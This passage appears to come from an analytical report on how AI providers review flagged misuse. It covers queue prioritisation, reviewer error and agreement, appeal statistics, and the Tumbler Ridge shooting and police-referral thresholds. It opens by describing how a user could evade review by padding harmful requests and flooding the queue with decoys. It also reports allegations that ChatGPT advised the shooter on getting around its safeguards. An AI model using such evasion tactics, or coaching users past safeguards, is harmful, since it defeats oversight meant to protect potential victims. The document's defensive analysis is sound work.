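Someone who knows how a provider orders its cases can try to have their own reviewed last. Review time is the easiest part of the cμ index to manipulate. An intruder who surrounds the harmful requests with pages of ordinary code might raise the review time from 30 minutes to two hours. The case's index would then fall from 240 to 60, putting it behind the fraud and barely ahead of the spam. A provider can prevent this by using the average review time for the category, which no single user can change much.

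Decoys are harder to deal with. If the intruder also uses throwaway accounts to send 50 fake threats, each with an index of 300, a single reviewer will need almost 17 hours to clear them before opening the intrusion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover coordinated floods like this. Software could link the accounts and group the threats into one case. It could also lower the estimated probability as reviewers find more fakes, and once the estimate fell below 8%, the intrusion would move ahead. But a real threat that arrived during the flood would lose priority too.

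Meta's system adjusts in a similar way. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, every five minutes it updates its estimates of each detector's reliability, giving older decisions less weight because users change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also ranks posts higher when their severity is uncertain, so reviewers see some posts mainly to help the system learn whether a detector works. In a test in August 2021, the whole system increased the value of the reviewed posts, measured by views and severity, by 13% over Meta's previous ranking with the same reviewing capacity. The uncertainty range was about 1% to 25%.

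A provider could also have reviewers check a small share of cases at random. Most of these reviews would find nothing serious. But a user who had worked out how to stay at the bottom of the queue could no longer count on being ignored, and the provider would learn what kinds of serious cases its ranking had placed too low.

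## How reviewers decide, and how often they err

A reviewer has to decide whether the user broke a rule and, if so, what to do about it. Studies of similar work suggest that people often disagree on such decisions and miss much of what they are looking for when it is rare.

### What reviewers may see and do

Privacy rules limit who can open a conversation and what reviewers can see. OpenAI gives its reviewers limited access to user information and has them work in secure systems. Anthropic employees can't open consumer conversations by default, but designated safety staff can do so to enforce the usage policy.

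Business customers get more protection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small set of approved reviewers and a log of every access, which the reviewers cannot alter. Some business customers can see a record of these accesses, but people on consumer plans cannot. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry lists the message, the team that viewed it and the reason, which is either a safety review or an incident. Entries don't identify the employee and can take two business days to arrive.

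For some businesses, the provider's reviewers may see no conversations. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its most capable models took effect in June 2026, but the company backed away from it less than three months later, after regulated companies objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under the replacement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software searches data that the customer stores and sends its flags to the customer's own reviewers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. They still review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires OpenAI to report.

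A customer's own reviewers may well make better decisions, since they know whether the company hired someone to test its security. They have strong reason to stop a thief who is using a stolen access key, but less reason to act when the person misusing the model is their own boss. OpenAI then has to decide whether to cut off the customer from only a category and a severity level, unless the customer chooses to share more.

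Reviewers who can read the conversation then choose an outcome, from dismissal to a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the violation and the user's record among the factors in that choice. Microsoft's reviewers have the narrower task of confirming or correcting the software's classification, following written guidelines.

OpenAI describes no second review of a decision to ban a user or dismiss a case, except in the deeper investigations it reserves for the most serious cases. Users can appeal wrongful bans, but a wrongful dismissal is likely to stand until the user is flagged again, because nobody has a reason to appeal it.

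### How long to spend on a case

Reviewers who spend more time on each case usually make fewer mistakes, but they review fewer cases. In the earlier example with a second-stage filter, 1,081 cases arrived each day, 81 of them were real, and reviewers had 90 hours. Suppose reviewers recognise more of the real cases the longer they spend on each one, with each extra minute helping less, and that they pick cases at random when they can't review them all.

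| Minutes per case | Share of real cases recognised | Cases reviewed | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1,081 | 45 |
| 5 | 80% | 1,081 | 65 |
| 10 | 90% | 540 | 36 |
| 20 | 95% | 270 | 19 |

Five minutes per case is the best of these options, even though reviewers who take 20 make far fewer mistakes on the cases they open. But five-minute reviews use all 90 hours, and queues grow very long when reviewers have no spare time. A provider with this workload would have to shorten reviews to about four minutes or hire more people.

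The provider could also vary how long reviewers spend on each case. If they spend three minutes on every case, they have about 36 hours left, enough to spend another 15 minutes on 144 of them. If those 144 include 90% of the real cases of misuse and reviewers recognise 95% of these, they catch 69. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the first reviewer was unsure, and a provider that requires one for every case may catch less misuse overall.

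### Reviewers who disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, people sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50. Across languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, although raw agreement was above 97% for both.

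The scam figures are more consistent than they look. Suppose two reviewers each label 2% of conversations as scams and agree on 97% of all conversations. They would agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is 0.23. Nearly all their agreement is on obviously harmless conversations. When one reviewer labels a conversation a scam, the other agrees only about a quarter of the time.

Written rules help reviewers agree somewhat more. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged Arabic posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions.

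If a rule has one right answer and two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of cases, their average error rate is therefore at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because reviewers can also make the same mistake.

### Missing what is rare

One mistake people tend to share is overlooking things they seldom find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. In the example above, real cases are rarer still, at 7.5%.

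Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate worse. If each reviewer recognises a real case with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers judge a case independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time when each reviewer is right 90% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. A majority vote helps only when the typical reviewer is right more than half the time. For rare and serious misuse, a provider could instead escalate a case if any one of three reviewers sees a problem. If each reviewer spots 40% of real cases, this would catch 78% of them, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

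The same thing seems to happen with text, which is closer to conversations than cell images are. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment in which 30 students looked for phishing emails that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. The survey uses it to illustrate a "prevalence paradox", in which people become less likely to notice an attack as attacks become rarer. It adds that when software deals with most attacks, people get little practice at spotting them. Trained reviewers may do better than students.

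Epping and colleagues tested some remedies on 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of all the images were test images, mixed in with the rest, and users learned the right answer after each one. When 20% of the test images also showed cancerous cells, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

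The researchers also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. People's estimates were often too low. In one set of group estimates, about three-quarters of the images rated between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The researchers corrected this with a formula fitted to the test images:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original estimate and q the corrected one. With an α of 1 and a β of 2, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes 80%. When the test images contained the real proportion of cancerous cells, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of those cells. Groups whose probability estimates the researchers had corrected missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells.

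A provider could copy this by mixing old cases with known answers into its queue and asking reviewers to estimate how likely each case is to be a violation. It probably wouldn't want to spend a third of its reviewers' time on test cases, though, and the study doesn't show how well a smaller share would work.

### False alarms and distressing material

Long runs of false alarms can also make people stop taking alarms seriously. Human-factors researchers call this *disuse* of a tool, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In a security operations centre, for example, an analyst who has dismissed the same automated alert about a possible intrusion 200 times may dismiss the next one without opening the logs.

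A more precise filter should make reviewers more accurate as well as less busy, because they will see real misuse more often. But more of what they read will also be disturbing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Reviewers at AI companies read some of the same kinds of material, such as child sexual abuse and plans for violence. If experienced reviewers leave because of this material, the provider loses the people best able to judge difficult cases.

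### Language models as reviewers

Pinterest labels a large sample of posts every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Language models now do almost all of this labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models are about 15 times faster than people, at less than a tenth of the cost, and that their accuracy is within about 3% of human reviewers'. The system can process more than a million items a day.

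These labels never lead to action against a user, so mistakes are easier to tolerate. Pinterest can estimate the model's error rate and correct the total. A provider that used the same model to decide on bans could correct its statistics the same way, but that wouldn't help the people it had wrongly banned. Dobi and colleagues also found double-digit differences in recall between models, so one provider's good result is weak evidence of how well another's model will perform.

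Average accuracy can hide poor results on difficult cases. *The Gray Area* (2026) looked at posts that divided Reddit's moderators and found that models also had more trouble with them. An AI provider's review queue probably contains many cases like these, since its software has already dealt with the obvious ones.

Models can also apply the same rules differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When their decisions differed, they had usually relied on different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then judged these disagreements independently, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). A provider that replaces its reviewing model may therefore change how it applies the same rules.

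### Language models as assistants

A model can also summarise the case or recommend an outcome and leave the decision to a person. This could save a lot of time on a conversation with hundreds of messages, but people tend to accept software's suggestions, and checking them takes a busy reviewer extra effort on every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

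In an invented example, a model wrongly clears 10% of real violations, and reviewers working alone would miss 20%. If reviewers judge each case independently of the model, and a violation is caught when either notices it, together they miss 2%. If reviewers instead accept the model's clearance four times out of five without checking, the combined miss rate is 8.4%, and the provider loses most of the benefit of the human review it is paying for.

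Summaries carry a further risk because a reviewer can't notice what they leave out. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. It also reports that explanations can make people rely too much on a model, but reduce this overreliance when checking the model is easy compared with doing the task alone. A summary that links each claim to the message supporting it should therefore be safer than a persuasive paragraph.

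Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance on it. But this takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so a provider might use it only for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

### What the appeal figures can show

The best-known figures about mistakes by AI providers come from appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives them for late 2024, and its later reports allow a comparison:

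| | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

It is tempting to conclude that 0.37% of the bans in 2026 were mistakes. But that assumes that every ban nobody appealed was correct. If every overturned ban was a mistake, the number of wrongful bans is

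overturned bans / (a × s)

where a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. If half of them appeal and 80% of these succeed, Anthropic wrongly banned 105,000 accounts, or 0.9%. If 5% appeal and half succeed, the number is 1.68 million, or nearly 15%. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both.

The 10.6% is also a poor estimate of the error rate, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Anthropic may also have rejected some valid appeals and granted some it should have rejected. Its bans include those for violating its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, and it doesn't say how many of the appeals concerned these. Software very likely made most of the bans, so neither percentage is a good measure of how often human reviewers err. Both also leave out cases where Anthropic failed to ban someone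 it should have.

Figures from other companies have similar problems. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that many rulings went to the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its EU figures for 2025, so dividing successful appeals by suspensions would make mistakes look rarer than they are. TikTok reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but a moderator who approved everything would be just as accurate if only 0.8% of posts broke the rules.

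### Measuring mistakes directly

To measure how often its reviewers err, a provider has to check decisions that nobody complained about. According to OpenAI's report on 2024, internal experts regularly reviewed its human reviewers' performance and gave them further training. The report doesn't give the human reviewers' error rate.

The simplest way for a provider to check reviewers' accuracy is to put test cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers judge correctly. If reviewers catch about 80% of violations, the provider needs roughly 250 planted violations to measure that rate to within five percentage points. Planting violations as conversations, instead of as cases already in the queue, also tests whether they are detected and how long they wait for review. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a version of this test on OpenAI from outside the company.

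Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise the planted violations used to test them. The provider also shouldn't plant too many at once, because people find more violations when violations are common, as the cell experiments showed. A reviewer who gets 50 planted violations in a week will probably do better that week than in an ordinary one.

In blind double review, a second person decides the same case without seeing the first decision. Comparing their decisions also gives an estimate of how many violations both people missed. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 cases and each finds 60 real violations, 45 of which are the same. The second reviewer found 45 of the first reviewer's 60, or 75%, so the second reviewer's 60 are probably about 75% of all the violations. The total would then be about 80. Together the reviewers found 75, so they missed about five. This estimate is too low if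 both tend to miss the same subtle cases, as the research on rare targets suggests they will.

Neither method finds misuse that software never flagged. To find it, the provider has to sample unflagged conversations, but a simple random sample is nearly useless when misuse is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. With 100 million conversations, that would be 100,000 missed cases a day.

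Pinterest samples suspicious posts more often and then corrects for this in its estimate. A post that had a one in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 posts, and one that had a one in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. For the same amount of reviewing, this put six to 11 times as many violations in the sample as sampling by views alone. But a single violation among posts that were unlikely to be selected can change the estimate substantially.

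The people or models who label the sample make mistakes too, and false alarms matter most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly flags, and r is the share of violations it catches. If f is 0.1%, r is 90% and the measured rate is 0.19%, the true rate is 0.1%. Without the correction, the provider would think misuse was almost twice as common as it is. Pinterest finds f and r by having people check a random part of the sample and comparing the model's labels with those of experts.

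This would be harder for AI providers than for Pinterest, because the sample would be mostly innocent people's private conversations. OpenAI lets people review possible child sexual exploitation only after a classifier flags it, so they can't check unflagged conversations for that harm. A provider could have a model read the sample and show people only what it flags, but then nobody would see the violations that both the classifier and the model missed. The provider could also ask users for permission to read their conversations, but fraudsters are unlikely to agree.

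## Deciding whether to warn the police or someone close to the user

For most kinds of misuse, a ban ends the case. But a ban is a weak response to a user who may be about to hurt someone, because people don't need a chatbot to carry out an attack. In those cases the provider also has to decide whether to warn the police, a parent or a friend. In June 2025 OpenAI decided against warning the police about a user, and the following February she killed eight people.

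### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software had detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to report her to the police. The company banned the account that month but did not report her. According to O'Leary, it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

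On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also injured about 25 people. About ten days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed the flag and the ban.

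Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave it to the police. The company's system for recognising banned users who come back had missed her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the original account if it found it today. In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI has confirmed all of this. The details of the internal argument come from the press and from people who are suing the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some saw a risk of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

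The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. A complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) alleges that Chris Lehane, who heads that team, or someone under him made the decision. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane was not involved, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no part.

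The two sides also describe the conversations differently. The Canadian Press cites reports by Mother Jones magazine that ChatGPT advised the user on how to get around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since ChatGPT may have refused many requests and still answered some that it should have refused.

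### What the courts have to decide

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, arguing that it should have warned the police and that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). Thirty people who were at the school filed their own suits in September. British Columbia sued later that month, seeking compensation for public money it spent after the shooting and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

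OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' lawsuits for two reasons. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that the law did not require it to tell the police. It made this second argument in a motion filed weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*). The court had not ruled on either argument by that date.

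The argument about duty depends on whether OpenAI is comparable to a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI says it has no such duty. A therapist knows the patient and has agreed to treat them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has examined none of them. But its staff had read this user's messages and considered calling the police, so they knew far more about her than about an ordinary user. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a Florida case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

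*오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column, points out that OpenAI's threshold is only an internal rule, so the law can require a warning about an account that falls below it. The plaintiffs also have to show that a referral would have prevented the shooting, which depends on how the police would have responded.

More evidence will become public, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted conversations secret, except for weapons instructions and references to living people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) notes that the parties still have to settle how much of the complete chat logs to seal.

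### Why faster review would not have helped

OpenAI's reviewers had finished by the end of June, at least 225 days before the attack. OpenAI has not published the exact turnaround time, but even an instant review would only have produced the same decision sooner. This case would probably look like a success in the company's statistics, because software flagged the account, people read the messages and the ban took effect within a month.

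The delay came from the threshold for referral, because once the case had fallen short of it, nothing in the process OpenAI has described would have led anyone to look at the case again. A provider could schedule a second review of each case that came close to a referral. For a banned user, the reviewer would check whether the person had opened a new account and whether anyone else had reported them. If OpenAI had considered a hundred such cases a month, second reviews of 30 minutes each would have taken 50 hours a month.

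OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting, so this was a failure of detection. Some of the 1,800 refusals probably happened on that account. According to OpenAI, the user complained about the newer version of ChatGPT after a series of safety replies, said she would switch to another AI and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. OpenAI describes this in its response to claims about updates from autumn 2025, which came months after it had banned the first account.

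Refusals could have served as a warning sign. A refusal already marks a request as problematic, and software can count each account's refusals and open a case when they pass a limit. But crime novelists also get refusals, so a provider would do better to count only those about violence against people and have the reviewer read the conversations behind them.

### The old threshold and the revised one

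In 2025, OpenAI reported users to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal. The current wording is almost the same, but OpenAI has changed what it counts as evidence of such a risk.

| | June 2025 | From early 2026 at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
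| Evidence | OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning | The user need not mention a target, means or timing |
| Outside help | | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | Ban only | OpenAI says it would make a referral |

People planning an attack have little reason to tell a chatbot where and when it will happen. They may ask about weapons one day and past shootings the next, without naming a target. The revised rule lets reviewers infer the danger from such a pattern, but two reviewers may well reach different conclusions. OpenAI uses structured criteria to rate the risk, which should make reviewers' decisions more consistent, but it has not published the criteria.

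The word "imminent" is still a problem because a provider that reads it strictly would reject the earliest warnings, which give the police the most time. In June 2025 the attack was almost eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew its date might reasonably have said that it was not imminent. OpenAI evidently no longer reads the word so strictly, since it says the same account would now qualify.

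O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned for violence in the past year and might have found this one. A provider that lowers its threshold should recheck cases that fell just short of the old one, since some of those users may still be planning an attack.

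Other companies' published rules are broader and less informative. Google's policy on government requests for user data allows disclosure when the company reasonably believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm, and mentions school shootings and bomb threats. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Neither policy commits the company to warning anyone, and a reader can't tell whether either company would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account.

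### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made about 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

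Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the revised threshold changed the number of referrals. Two hundred could be ten times as many as a year before, or about the same number from more users. It is also unclear how selective OpenAI is. Its specialists referred four out of five cases if they investigated 250 in depth, but only one in a hundred if they investigated 20,000. In the latter case, their mistakes would probably be mostly among the cases they did not refer.

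OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of referrals over violence. A reporting law and hash matching apply to child abuse images, but OpenAI has no equivalent of either for threats of violence.

The same page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from government agencies in those six months, or about 14 a quarter. OpenAI made far more referrals than that in the following quarter. If the two periods are similar, OpenAI approaches the authorities about urgent dangers much more often than they approach OpenAI. Its threshold for referral therefore strongly influences which cases the police hear about.

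OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering July to December 2026. The report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referral counts by country. The most useful additions would be the time from flag to referral and the number of cases that specialists considered but did not refer. A provider could also check how many of the people it decided not to report later appeared in news of an attack. This check would miss some people, but it would still be the most direct evidence of whether the threshold for reporting is too high.

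### Warning a parent or a friend

OpenAI's published rule for contacting the police concerns harm to others. When users may harm themselves, OpenAI relies on ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, emergency help. The company may also notify someone the user knows.

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenager's. If software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. It tells them only what they need to support the teenager, and they can't read the conversations. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

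Neither alert could have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI didn't introduce parental controls until that autumn. According to Judge Corley's order, the Tumbler Ridge user identified herself as a minor, so the newer rule might cover a similar user today if a parent had linked the accounts. But a parent can also be one of the people in danger, as the user's mother was. An alert to the family is therefore a poor substitute for a referral to the police when the threat is to other people.

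Adults can choose a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes how this works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software looks for signs that the user is talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
3. If it sends a conversation for human review, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact.
4. A trained reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether the situation may be serious.
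5. If so, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up and encouraging them to get in touch. It includes no part of the conversation.

OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour. The help page does not mention this target, and it warns people not to treat the feature as an emergency service.

An hour is demanding, because a team that meets the target on average can still miss it often. Take the earlier example of a single reviewer who finishes ten cases an hour. With nine arrivals an hour, average turnaround is exactly one hour, but about 37% of cases take longer. In this model the share that takes longer than t hours is

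e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

where μ and λ are the service and arrival rates, as before. To finish 95% of cases within an hour, the reviewer can accept only about seven an hour and must be free for roughly 30% of the time. The team also has to work through the night. The target leaves out the time before software flags the conversation and the time before the contact reads the message.

Telling the user first is more honest than a secret report, and the user may call the friend before OpenAI does. But someone who doesn't want help may close the app or remove the contact. Telling the user first would be a bad rule for threats against other people, because a warning could lead an attacker to act sooner or destroy evidence.

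The feature also misses many people. It is optional, covers only personal accounts, and works only if the user has picked a contact who agreed to the role. This excludes people with nobody to name, who may be among those at greatest risk.

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have done badly in tests. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that expected alerts did not arrive. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) says that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five areas. When a parent receives no alert, the classifier may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have dismissed it, or it may still be waiting for review. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only OpenAI can tell which one occurred.

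### How well violent talk predicts violence

A lower threshold means giving more weight to what people say. Research on threat assessment, or judging whether someone who seems dangerous will act, shows that such statements are weak evidence on their own.

A reviewer needs to know how many of the people who talk about violence will commit it. In an FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in public places, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) found that 56% had told someone of their intent or otherwise revealed it. But the study included only people who attacked, so it can't be used to estimate how many people who talk about violence go on to commit it. Most people who tell a chatbot about killing someone are writing fiction, joking or angry, and attacks are so rare that even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms.

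Explicit threats are stronger evidence than violent talk, yet most people who make them don't kill anyone. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) followed 613 people in Australia convicted of making such threats. Within ten years, 44% had a conviction for further violence, and 3% had committed homicide. Courts had considered these threats serious enough to punish, so the share of killers among people a classifier flags is probably far lower. The violence could also come years later, so it is hard to tell whether any danger is imminent.

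Assessors judge threats better when they know more about the person. Cornell and colleagues (2018) examined 1,865 threats that school teams in Virginia had assessed. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high when the team had classified it as serious. School staff can talk to the student, the family and the people who heard the threat, but an AI provider's reviewers have only the messages and the account's history. They often don't know whether the user owns a gun or has hurt anyone.

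This evidence gives reason to doubt how well a provider can predict violence from a conversation, which weighs against sending police to someone's door because of one. It equally supports passing more cases to people who can look up the missing facts. According to The Decoder, the Tumbler Ridge user had also simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Someone who saw the user's activity on both platforms would have had more reason to worry than OpenAI or Roblox did alone.

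### Where to set the threshold

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, B the harm that a referral prevents on average if they will, and C the harm that it does if they won't. A referral does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose reporting a harmless person does 10 points of harm and reporting a real attacker prevents 990. The provider should then report a user when the chance that they are an attacker is at least 1%. Among users who just reach that threshold, it would report 99 harmless people for every attacker. If the police could prevent only a tenth as much harm, 99 points instead of 990, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Messaging a friend might do 1 point of harm if the user is in no danger and prevent 495 if they are, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%.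 This is a good reason to require less evidence for warning a friend than for warning the police.

Those who want a lower threshold for police referrals argue mainly that deaths are irreversible, while most mistaken reports can be corrected. Because the conversation is private, the provider may be the only one who knows about the danger. Banning the user can make things worse, because the provider can no longer see what they are doing and they can open another account or move to another company's model. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that companies should not be left to regulate themselves and that the law should require them to report violent threats.

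The main objection to a lower threshold is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and a lower threshold means that more strangers read these conversations and more names reach the police. OpenAI already has staff read flagged conversations, so the threshold arguably affects only the last step, but that step is the most serious one for the user. An OpenAI reviewer can close an account, while the police can search a home and keep a record for years. In some countries the police may also treat criticism of the government as a threat, so a provider can't safely use one threshold everywhere without considering who will receive the report.

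OpenAI's own privacy argument has had mixed success. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI would not give the conversations to the British Columbia government. It then cited privacy in asking the court to seal them, and Judge Corley found that no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. That ruling concerned court records about a user who had died, so it offers little guidance on what a provider may disclose about living users. A company also has its own interest in keeping embarrassing answers out of public view.

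A mistaken report can bring armed officers to someone's door, which is frightening and can turn violent, especially if the person is in a mental health crisis. Even a correct report can mislead the police. In a Brazilian case linked to a disclosure by OpenAI, a man spent 54 days in custody over alleged plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and according to Rijo, the man's lawyer complained that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A provider could reduce this risk by sending both sides of the relevant exchange and stating what it doesn't know, such as whether the user was writing a story.

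A third worry is that people with violent or suicidal thoughts will stop talking about them. Evidence from therapy suggests that this can lead to deaths. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states as they introduced laws on therapists' duty to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their thoughts, and some therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of state-level data, and therapy probably prevents more violence than chatbots do. But users can leave a chatbot much more easily than patients can change therapists.

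People who favour more referrals can reply that most users would never notice a small change in the threshold, since even a rise from two referrals a day to ten would affect only a tiny share of conversations. But people's fear may depend more on publicity than on the number of referrals, and a single widely reported mistake could discourage many who were never at risk of one. Providers could limit this effect by saying plainly what they report to the police and by excluding self-harm, so that someone who mentions suicide knows that the company may message a friend but won't send the police.

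A lower threshold is easiest to justify for referrals that don't lead straight to an emergency response. OpenAI has promised Canada direct points of contact with Canadian police. A provider could use such a contact to pass on a worrying but uncertain case and ask whether the police already know the person. If an officer first checked the records and decided that no visit was needed, C would be smaller, so the threshold could be lower. This works only if the police have time for the check and don't treat every report from an AI company as an emergency.

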